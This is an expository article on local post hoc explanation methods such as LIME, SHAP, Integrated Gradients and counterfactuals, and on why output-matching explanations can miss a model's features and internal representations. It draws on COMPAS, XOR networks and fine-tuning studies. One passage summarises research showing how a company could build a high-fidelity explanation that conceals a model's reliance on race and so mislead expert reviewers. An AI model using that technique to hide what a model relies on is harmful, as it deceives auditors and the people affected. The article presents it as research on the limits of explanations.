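# Why local explanations of black-box models can miss what the models have learned

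## What is a local post hoc explanation, and what is it meant to show?

Machine learning builds a predictor, or *model*, from examples. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the recorded answers in a body of data. The model then makes predictions about new cases, such as the probability that a patient has the flu, a label for a photograph, or a decision on a loan application. *Features* are the facts that describe a case to the model, such as a temperature, an income or the brightness of a pixel.

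A person can read a model made of three if-then rules, or a weighted sum of five features, and see how it reached its answer. Deep neural networks are too complicated to read this way because they pass their input through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term *black box* for a function that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by its owner. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts consult on the risk that a person will be arrested again, is a black box because it is secret. An image classifier can be one even if its weights are published, because it can still be too complicated to follow. In both cases, people mostly have to work with the model's inputs and outputs.

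People who use such a model, or are affected by it, usually want to know about one case. In medicine, according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the question is why this patient received this prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things a person might want from an explanation of an automated decision: to understand why it was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Developers worry that a model may score well for a bad reason. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the answer. Nobody would spot this from the predictions alone, but a list of the reasons for a single prediction would include the ID number.

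A *local post hoc explanation* is an attempt to supply such reasons. It is local because it concerns one prediction. It is post hoc because, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes, the model makes its prediction first and a separate procedure then constructs the explanation. This procedure does not change the model. Very often the explanation is a second, simpler model, called a *surrogate*, fitted to the outputs of the black box.

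### How LIME works

The best-known procedure of this kind is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means it works on any model it can query. LIME and SHAP, which is described below, are still the two most widely adopted post hoc methods, according to *From XAI to Stories* (2026).

LIME starts by cutting the input into *interpretable components*, pieces that mean something to a person. These are words in a text and "superpixels" (connected patches of similar pixels) in an image. The black box itself may use a different representation. A text classifier may run on word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words), and an image classifier on three colour values per pixel. If the input $x$ has $d'$ components, LIME writes it as $x'$, a string of $d'$ ones, each one meaning that the component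 is present.

Next the procedure switches components off at random. It picks how many to keep, then which ones, and the result is a string $z'$ of ones and zeros. Each string corresponds to an altered input $z$, a *perturbation*: the sentence with some words missing, or the photograph with some patches greyed out. LIME feeds every $z$ to the black box and records the output $f(z)$. It then gives each perturbation a weight according to how close it lies to the original,

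$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The choice of perturbations and weights defines the *neighbourhood* of $x$, the set of inputs over which the explanation has to fit.

In the last step, LIME uses regression to find a linear formula $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, with one weight per component, that approximates the recorded outputs. To keep the formula short, it allows only $K$ nonzero weights. The lasso, a standard technique, selects the $K$ components, and a least-squares fit then sets their weights, with closer perturbations counting for more. These weights are the explanation. They form an *attribution*, a list of numbers that supposedly gives each feature's share in the prediction. In the flu example of Ribeiro and colleagues, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the diagnosis and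 "no fatigue" counts against it.

In general form the method solves

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\,\Bigl[\,\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)\,\Bigr].$$

Here $\xi(x)$ is the explanation of the prediction for $x$, and "argmin" picks out the $g$ that makes the expression after it as small as possible. $G$ is the family of models that count as readable, such as linear formulas or small decision trees. $f$ is the black box. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ in the neighbourhood that $\pi_x$ defines; in practice it is the weighted squared error

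$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. For linear formulas, LIME sets it to infinity if more than $K$ weights are nonzero, which rules those formulas out.

This objective depends on the black box only through its outputs $f(z)$, not on how $f$ computes them. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this design so that one procedure could explain random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. They also noted that some model behaviour cannot be described in terms of patches switched on and off.

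### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different starting point: the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In their method, SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is what they have to divide. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

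$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every subset of $F$ that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the fraction in front as the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all features are added one by one in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding feature $i$, taken over all possible orders.

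Suppose a model scores the phrase "not bad" at 0.9 for positive sentiment, "bad" alone at 0.1, "not" alone at 0.5 and an empty text at 0.5. Adding "not" to the empty text changes nothing, and adding it to "bad" raises the score by 0.8, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0.4. Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the score by 0.4, and adding it to "not" raises the score by 0.4, so its value is 0. The two values add up to 0.4, the distance from 0.5 to 0.9, as they should. But "bad" gets a value of 0 even though adding or removing it always changes the model's score.

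The term $v(S)$ in the formula is awkward to compute because most models cannot run with features missing. SHAP handles this by *averaging out* the absent features. It holds the features in $S$ at their actual values, substitutes other values for the rest, and takes the mean of the model's outputs. The analyst chooses where the substitutes come from. Suppose a model predicts the price of a very large house, and the absent feature is the number of rooms. The analyst can draw room counts from other very large houses (the conditional version), draw them from all houses, including one-room cottages (the marginal version), or use a single fixed reference number. Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional and marginal versions agree only if the features are independent of one another. Otherwise they give different Shapley values for the same prediction by the same model.

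LIME and SHAP are closer relatives than they look. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style regression returns exactly the Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of components and $|z'|$ the number switched on. This weight is largest when nearly everything or nearly nothing is on. So a copy of the input with almost all of it blanked out matters as much as a copy with almost none of it blanked out, and SHAP is "local" only in the sense that it explains one prediction. What it gains in return is an exact sum: the attributions, added to the average output $\phi_0$, equal $f(x)$. LIME's weights carry no such guarantee.

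### Gradients, rules and counterfactuals

In a linear model, a feature's coefficient is the amount the output changes when the feature increases by one unit. The nearest thing a neural network has to a coefficient is the *gradient* $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the slope of the output at the input in question. But the gradient fails where the function is flat. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with one input, $x$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output depends only on $x$.

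Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up the slopes along a straight line that runs to $x$ from a *baseline* $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the flat network example, with a baseline of 0, the single feature gets the full attribution of 1.

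An *anchor* is an if-then rule that almost entirely determines a model's prediction for the inputs that satisfy it. In *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a rule qualifies if, with high probability, the model gives the same prediction for at least 95% of those inputs as their other features vary. For a model of personal income, an early version of the method in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) produced the rule that anyone with no education beyond high school gets the prediction "$50,000 or less".

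A *counterfactual* explanation names a change, preferably the smallest, that would have altered the outcome. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They state explicitly that such an explanation describes how the decision depends on external facts, not the algorithm's internal logic.

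### Three claims

That last disclaimer is unusual. Most explanations are heat maps or bar charts, which readers can interpret in several ways.

The weakest reading is that the explanation agrees with the model's outputs. This is *fidelity*, and it is easy to measure. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines the disagreement between a surrogate $g$ and a black box $f$ as

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[(g(X)-f(X))^2\bigr],$$

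the average squared difference between their outputs on inputs drawn from a distribution $\mu$. Anyone who can query both models can estimate it. The figure means little without $\mu$, because a surrogate can match the black box well over a wide neighbourhood and poorly right beside the input it is supposed to explain. Nor does fidelity have anything to do with being right about the world; a good surrogate copies the black box's mistakes too.

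A stronger reading is that the explanation names the features the model depends on. An even stronger reading is that it describes the *internal representations* the model has formed. Each layer of a network turns what it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. The network's internal representation of an input is the pattern of activations that encodes that input on the way to an output. A *concept* is a property that a person can name, such as "striped" or "negated". A network may have a pattern of activations that corresponds to a given concept, or it may work without one.

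In *Nothing Else Matters*, an anchor for a photograph of a zebra consists of a few superpixels. If a random picture replaces everything else, the network still outputs "zebra" about 95% of the time, even when the animal's head and some of its legs are missing. This is good evidence about the network's outputs, at least for collages of this sort, and fair evidence that it does not need a head to recognise a zebra. But it does not show whether the network has learned a general concept of stripes, which it might also use for tigers and deckchairs, or one particular texture that occurs only on zebras.

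In the text example from *Anchors*, a neural network classifies the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight here, and the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". One network might have learned "not bad" as a fixed phrase, while another might have learned a general representation of negation that reverses whatever comes next. Both could return the same scores for this sentence and for every version of it with words deleted. An explainer that uses only those scores would then give both networks the same explanation.

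Several attribution methods ignore a network's internals by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions, however different they are inside, and they call this *implementation invariance*. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet the requirement, and so does SHAP, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. The requirement is reasonable if attribution means dividing credit for an output among the inputs, but it also means that these attributions cannot show how such networks differ inside. Queries can still rule some things out. If removing the stripes from an image never changes a network's answer, the stripes don't decide it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is therefore a little too strong in treating the gap between a query-based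 explanation and the model's actual reasoning as irremovable in general.

The stronger readings require *faithfulness*, the usual term for how far an explanation reflects what the model computes, beyond matching its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature and argued that it should be treated as a matter of degree. They also insisted on distinguishing it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but misrepresents how the model reached the prediction.

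People who use fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state explicitly. Rudin rejects it because a near-perfect imitation may use entirely different features. There is some evidence that language models can agree on answers without agreeing on reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time to see how much each model's answer depended on it. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but its sentence-by-sentence attributions accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's attributions. Part of this difference arises because models easily agree on the right answer, and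 the difference reversed among questions that both models got right. The study also compares whole language models with one another, whereas LIME fits a small formula to one model around one input, so the findings apply to LIME only by analogy.

Fidelity is therefore a claim only about outputs on a stated set of inputs, and it is by far the easiest of the three claims to check. The value of these explanations depends on how much fidelity supports the other two claims, about the features a model relies on and the representations it has formed.

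## How can an explanation match a model's outputs and still miss what it uses?

A surrogate can match a model's outputs by using a feature that the model doesn't, as long as that feature usually occurs with one the model does use. An explanation that names the right features can still miss how the model represents them, because two networks can reach the same answers through different internal steps. Well-chosen queries often reveal a wrong feature, but they cannot reveal a difference in internal steps if the outputs agree on every input.

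### A different feature, the same prediction

If a surrogate matches the black box on 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and Rudin argues that people cannot trust such explanations. The more serious objection is that the surrogate "might use completely different features" from the black box, so its explanation can be wrong even when their outputs match.

Suppose a model rates defendants as high risk if they have a prior conviction, and uses no other information. In a population of 1,000 people, 500 have a prior conviction. Of those 500, 475 have had a court-appointed lawyer, and so have 25 of the other 500. An analyst who knows the model's outputs but not its formula proposes a surrogate rule that rates people as high risk if they have had a court-appointed lawyer. This rule agrees with the model on 950 people, the 475 with both a conviction and a lawyer and the 475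 with neither, so its fidelity is 95%. As an explanation, however, it is wrong for all 1,000 people, because the model doesn't use information about lawyers.

An analyst whose data included both facts would soon find that convictions fit the model's outputs better. The mistake becomes likely when the data lack the feature the model uses, or when the model uses that feature in a way the surrogate cannot reproduce. Both conditions held in the best-known attempt to explain a secret model from outside.

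### COMPAS and ProPublica

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts consult. Its reporters could not run the software on cases of their choosing. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with public criminal records. They fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, to data on 6,172 defendants. It predicted whether a defendant had received a medium or high score instead of a low one. The features were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

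The regression gave substantial weight to race. For a white man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the estimated chance of a medium or high score is about 18%. For a black man with the same record, it is about 26%, or 45% higher. ProPublica wrote in its news story that the test had "isolated the effect of race". It also reported there that race is not among the 137 questions behind the score. Any influence of race would therefore have to come through answers that correlate with it.

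Rudin objects that ProPublica treated its regression as a description of COMPAS. The regression is a surrogate, and race may have received weight in it by making up for something the surrogate lacked. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) proposed that the missing factor was age. According to the company's guide for practitioners, the score is a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the risk. If the guide is right, someone with no criminal history who is arrested for the first time should have the lowest score possible at that age, and a plot of everyone's score against age should have a straight lower edge.

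Along the edge, the general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the version ProPublica published used three age groups. Neither can follow this curve closely. Race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a weight on race could absorb part of the error.

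Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder using four kinds of model, each with and without race as an input. Typical errors ranged from 0.506 to 0.562 with race and from 0.520 to 0.572 without it. All four models did slightly better with race, but the gain was so small that the researchers suggested COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

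That suggestion is tentative. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score, and even their best models predicted the remainder poorly. Nor can an accurate imitation of COMPAS, with or without race as an input, prove whether COMPAS uses stand-ins for race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the company's reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. The company called the formula in its guide an informal description, so COMPAS may treat age nonlinearly, but the company did not confirm that it does.

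*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rebuttal by criminologists, also criticizes the ProPublica report's statistics and concludes that the report failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. The objection about surrogates applies only to ProPublica's regression. ProPublica also found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. These percentages come from counting COMPAS's outputs, so they hold regardless of the formula that produced the scores. People still disagree about whether the difference amounts to unfairness.

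One way to avoid the mistake is to report a range for how much a model might rely on a variable. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) takes all the models in a chosen family that approximate the COMPAS violence score well, and computes the most and the least that any of them relies on race and sex. A wide range would mean that the outputs alone can't determine how much COMPAS relies on them. The bounds apply to COMPAS itself only if its reliance lies within what the chosen family can express, which outsiders cannot check.

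*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) shows how easily features can replace one another in this sort of data. It examines accurate models that predict reoffending, rather than the COMPAS score, for 7,214 defendants in Broward County. Some of the models did not rely on race at all, and race tended to be important only in models where prior criminal history was not.

Rudin, who would rather replace black boxes with readable models than explain them, proposes calling such explanations "summaries of predictions". That term would suit ProPublica's regression, which describes, within the limits of its form, how scores varied with race among defendants who were similar on the recorded variables.

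### Perfect fidelity is not enough

The correlation in the lawyer example was imperfect, but an explanation can miss what a model uses even when their outputs match exactly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, point out that high fidelity ensures only a high correlation between the predictions of the explanation and those of the black box. Their proof uses two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that always have the same value in the data. The black box outputs 1 when $x_2 \geq 0$, and the explanation outputs 1 when $x_1 \geq 0$, so the two always agree on real data. If the law forbids using $x_2$ but allows $x_1$, the explanation hides the black box's use of the forbidden feature.

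Real features seldom match perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. Let $B$ be a black box that uses forbidden features. Let $L$ be the share of cases on which two models disagree. Then there is a presentable explanation $E_+$, one that omits the forbidden features and includes those that people expect to see, with

$$L(E_+, B) \;\leq\; L(E,B) + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A.$$

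$E$ is the best explanation without any restriction on features. The term $\varepsilon_R$ is the share of cases on which the black box $B$ disagrees with the best model that meets the restriction. It is small when the permitted features carry enough information to reconstruct the forbidden ones. The term $\varepsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that model must meet the same restriction. If $E$ disagrees with $B$ on 2% of cases, $\varepsilon_R$ is 3% and $\varepsilon_A$ is 1%, then some explanation that uses only permitted features disagrees with $B$ on at most $2 + 2\times 3 + 1 = 9\%$ of cases. A company that wanted to conceal its use of race could search for this explanation and truthfully advertise at least 91% fidelity.

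Lakkaraju and Bastani tested such explanations on people with expertise in law and criminal justice. The participants were far more willing to trust a classifier that used race and gender when the explanation left those features out.

### What better queries can fix

ProPublica had only a table of past scores, but LIME and SHAP can query the model. In the lawyer example, an explainer can delete the court-appointed lawyer from a defendant's record, keep the conviction, and run the model again. The output stays the same, whereas deleting only the conviction changes it every time. Explainers that vary one feature at a time therefore show that the model uses the conviction and not the lawyer.

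Measuring fidelity on suitable inputs also reveals the mismatch. Suppose the analyst makes up records in which convictions and lawyers independently each occur half the time. On those records the lawyer rule agrees with the model only 50% of the time, down from 95%, although neither the rule nor the model has changed.

An explainer with query access does not necessarily use it this way. For example, a model might output 1 for a defendant who has both a conviction and a lawyer, compared with an average output of 0.5. SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two features. Its marginal version, which replaces an absent feature with values from the whole population, assigns 0.5 to the conviction and 0 to having a lawyer. Its conditional version, which draws replacements only from people who share the known features, assigns 0.275 to the conviction and 0.225 to having a lawyer. Having a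 lawyer gets a share because knowing about it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.95, even though the model does not use that feature.

Despite this advantage, the marginal version and other methods that change one input at a time query the model on improbable or impossible people, such as a defendant with five prior convictions who was first arrested this morning. The model's output for such people may be a poor guide to how it treats real cases.

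### Two networks, one function

An explainer can use good queries and name exactly the right features, yet still miss the model's internal representations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of methods for studying networks' internals, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note that LIME and SHAP describe how sensitive an output is to its inputs, not the mechanism that computes the output.

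Better sampling will not solve this problem. If an explainer gets the same outputs from two models, it must return the same explanation for both, as in the earlier "not bad" example. This is also true when the explainer samples at random, because the same random choices lead to the same result.

A very small example shows what can go missing. "Exclusive or", or XOR, is the rule that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Write $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for the function that returns $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the most common building block of neural networks. Here are two networks, each with two hidden units, that compute XOR:

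$$A(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

$$B(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden units of $A$ | Hidden units of $B$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

In network $A$, one hidden unit responds when only the first input is on, and the other responds when only the second is on. In network $B$, one hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, and the other responds only when both are. The networks also discard different information, since the hidden units of $A$ have the same values whether both inputs are off or both are on, while those of $B$ have the same values whichever single input is on.

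An explanation built only from the four outputs cannot show any of this. For example, SHAP at the input (1, 1), with absent features drawn evenly from 0 and 1, starts from an average output of 0.5. Fixing either feature at 1 leaves the average at 0.5, because the other is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Fixing the remaining feature then lowers the output to 0. Each feature is fixed last in half the orderings, so each gets $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(-0.5) = -0.25$. These values are the same for $A$ and $B$, as are LIME's weights and any counterfactual over these inputs.

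The two networks give different outputs for some fractional inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), $A$ outputs 0 and $B$ outputs 1, so an explainer that tried that point would detect the difference. Trying it would make sense for a feature such as temperature, but not for one such as "has a prior conviction", which can only be true or false.

### Why some researchers require this blindness

Other pairs of networks agree on fractional inputs as well. Sundararajan and colleagues give this one:

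$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

Network $f$ subtracts 1 after its first inner unit, and $g$ subtracts it before. When $x_1$ is below 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU differ, but neither is positive, so the outer ReLU turns both into 0. No query can therefore distinguish $f$ from $g$.

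The attribution methods DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation assign different attributions to $f$ and $g$. They pass credit backwards from the output one layer at a time, so their results depend on the network's layers. Integrated Gradients assigns the same attributions to both because it uses only slopes of the overall function.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a flaw that both methods can give different attributions to networks with equal outputs. This violates implementation invariance, their rule that such networks get equal attributions. They argue that attribution only divides credit among the inputs. Their practical concern was that attributions would vary with accidents of training, such as the random starting point. A network often has more adjustable numbers than its function needs, so these accidents can lead training to different values that compute the same function.

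Likewise, if two banks' models make the same decision on every possible applicant, the banks should arguably give a rejected applicant the same reasons. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that LIME also satisfies the rule. They acknowledge that their own method does not address how features interact or what logic the network uses.

### How different can the insides be?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the answer for a simple class of networks, those with two layers and no ReLU:

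$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the input $x$ into the hidden representation $h = W_1 x$, and $W_2$ turns $h$ into the output. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged because $Q^{-1}$ in the second layer cancels $Q$ in the first. The hidden values can still change. For example, two hidden units that held $a$ and $b$ might now hold $a+b$ and $a-b$.

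Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the weights that solve a given task as well as possible, and found that the hidden representation can be nearly anything. To illustrate this, they picked a solution to a task about items in a hierarchy that performs perfectly well even though the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

They did something similar to a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set. The exact scores may have changed, but other changes to a network preserve those too. For instance, one can duplicate a hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Changes of this kind can still alter which images have similar hidden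 representations, and researchers often compare two networks by measuring that similarity.

Braun and colleagues used an optimiser to put the elephant in the digit network's representations. When they trained the network in the ordinary way from small starting weights, its representations did reflect the digit classes. Their result shows that networks with the same outputs can have different representations, but leaves open which representations training usually produces.

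Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks produced in two different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and outputting that pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel, and each hidden unit's activations can be shown as a picture in the same way. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard method, and its picture looks identical to the original.

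The two networks produce practically the same image, but their hidden units differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the hidden units form an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry emerges only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes the two sides of the face separately when one computation could serve for both, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. LIME would give practically the same explanation for both networks of why a certain pixel is dark.

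This evidence is striking, but the sample is small. The paper analyses three such pictures in depth, in a toy setting, and its evidence that large language models have the same problem is indirect. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right in three trials out of three when adding up pencils, pens and erasers, but wrong in three out of three when adding up chickens, ducks and geese.

Gradient descent does not always produce a patchwork. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, some of them with an added penalty that favours hidden activations a second network can compress. Both groups draw nearly the same image, but the hidden units of the networks trained with the penalty follow the butterfly's symmetry more closely.

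### Does it matter, if the outputs are right?

Kumar and colleagues consider the objection that if the skull looks right, it may not matter how the network draws it. This is largely correct for a finished network that nobody will modify, because two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs will also do so on new ones, however strange one of them is inside. Braun and colleagues prove that in their linear networks, neither low error on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs forces the hidden representation to reflect the structure of the task. A tangled representation is therefore not, by itself, proof that a network will fail on new cases.

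In practice, however, people know only that two models agree on the inputs they have tried. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to do division in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. Within 1,000 steps it answered at least 99% of its training problems correctly. It got nearly all unseen problems wrong for tens of thousands more steps, then reached 99% on those at around step 79,000. An explainer confined to the training problems would have had almost the same answers to work with at step 1,000 and step 79,000. Yet regular patterns had been forming gradually inside the network throughout. When Sheppard and colleagues added their penalty on hidden activations, the network needed about a twelfth as many steps to reach 99% on unseen problems.

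Testing the model on unseen problems would also have revealed the failure, without anyone examining its internals. This works in modular arithmetic, where one can list every problem, but it is harder for a medical model because its future patients can't be known in advance.

The reply is weakest when someone later changes the model. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention. The XOR networks are a simple case. Suppose an engineer freezes their hidden units and trains a new output layer to detect when both inputs are on. Network $B$ has a hidden unit for that. The new layer can't learn the task from network $A$, because $A$'s hidden units have the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the new task is to tell which of the two inputs is on, $A$ succeeds and $B$ cannot. No explanation of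 the original outputs could have revealed these differences.

Small random changes to the weights have unequal effects too. Braun and colleagues show that the expected damage to their linear networks grows with

$$\lVert W_1 X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2,$$

the total size of the hidden activations on the training inputs $X$ plus that of the output weights. Among networks that compute the same function, the most robust are those that keep this sum as small as possible, and in these the similarities between hidden representations do reflect the task. An elephant-shaped representation costs nothing until somebody disturbs the weights.

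Yang and Park (2026) provide the most direct evidence about further training in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so a model could learn their positions only from the statements. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and their final errors all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then trained every model further, or *fine-tuned* it, on the new task of finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The fine-tuning examples used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, but the test mixed the two groups.

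Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. The models' original errors accounted for only 17% of the variation. Many of the weak models did well on unmixed examples, so success on those examples did not show which models were weak.

To test whether representations were responsible, Yang and Park continued training two poor models while pulling the activations in the fifth of their six layers towards those of one of the best models. They kept up the pull during fine-tuning, and accuracy on the mixed test rose to 28% and 27%. They also trained the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs. The outputs became more alike, but accuracy on the mixed test stayed at about 7%. This is close to a direct test of whether fidelity predicts later behaviour, and fidelity predicted it poorly. The test is not ideal because the models were not functionally identical. A poor model and the good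 one agreed on the most likely next character 81% of the time before the imitation training and 83 to 84% afterwards.

The result partly carries over to small but real language models. The developers of Pythia-160M, a public model, trained it ten times from different random starts. Yang and Park taught the worst of the ten some facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked it questions that required combining two of them. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 22% accuracy. Pulling a late layer towards the representation of a better run gave 40%, while pulling it towards the model's own earlier state gave 26%. Doing the same with early layers transferred nothing. A larger version, Pythia-410M, showed a similar pattern.

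Park's earlier *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) suggests the same. In that study, how closely representations aligned during the original training predicted how well models could apply what they learned about newly added cities to other tasks.

It is much harder to predict from a representation how a particular model will turn out. Yang and Park found no measure that reliably identifies the good models before fine-tuning. When they ranked all 278 models by their most informative measure, a simple readout of the internal activations, the top tenth included only 7 of the 15 best models.

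## What is lost when the explainer divides the input differently from the model?

The explainer in the XOR example varied the same two inputs that the networks received. LIME usually works on different units from the model. It switches words or patches on and off, while the model computes with embeddings or pixels.

Write $h_x$ for the rule that turns a string of switches $z'$ into an altered copy of the input $x$. The explainer then learns about the model $f$ only through the function

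$$F(z') = f(h_x(z')).$$

With $d'$ switches there are at most $2^{d'}$ altered copies. If the model responds to a property that no setting of the switches changes, that dependence cannot be detected from $F$. A weighted sum loses more, because it cannot represent any *interactions* in $F$, which are parts of the response that depend on several components jointly.

### Sepia photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They point out that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain this label. The tone belongs to the whole photograph, so every patch left visible is still sepia.

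Suppose the model's retro score is a weighted sum of the photograph's average red, green and blue values. By default, LIME's software fills each switched-off patch with that patch's average colour. This leaves the photograph's average colour unchanged, so the model returns the same score for every perturbation. LIME therefore gives every patch a weight of zero, and its explanation doesn't show the simple rule the model follows.

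If the explainer fills the patches with neutral grey instead, each patch gets a weight that grows with its size and the strength of its tint. The sky, the faces and the wallpaper all get a little weight, and a reader would have to guess that colour is what they have in common. Letting the explainer restore neutral colours to the whole photograph would reveal the rule at once, but somebody would have to suspect the colour before adding that option.

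### "Not bad"

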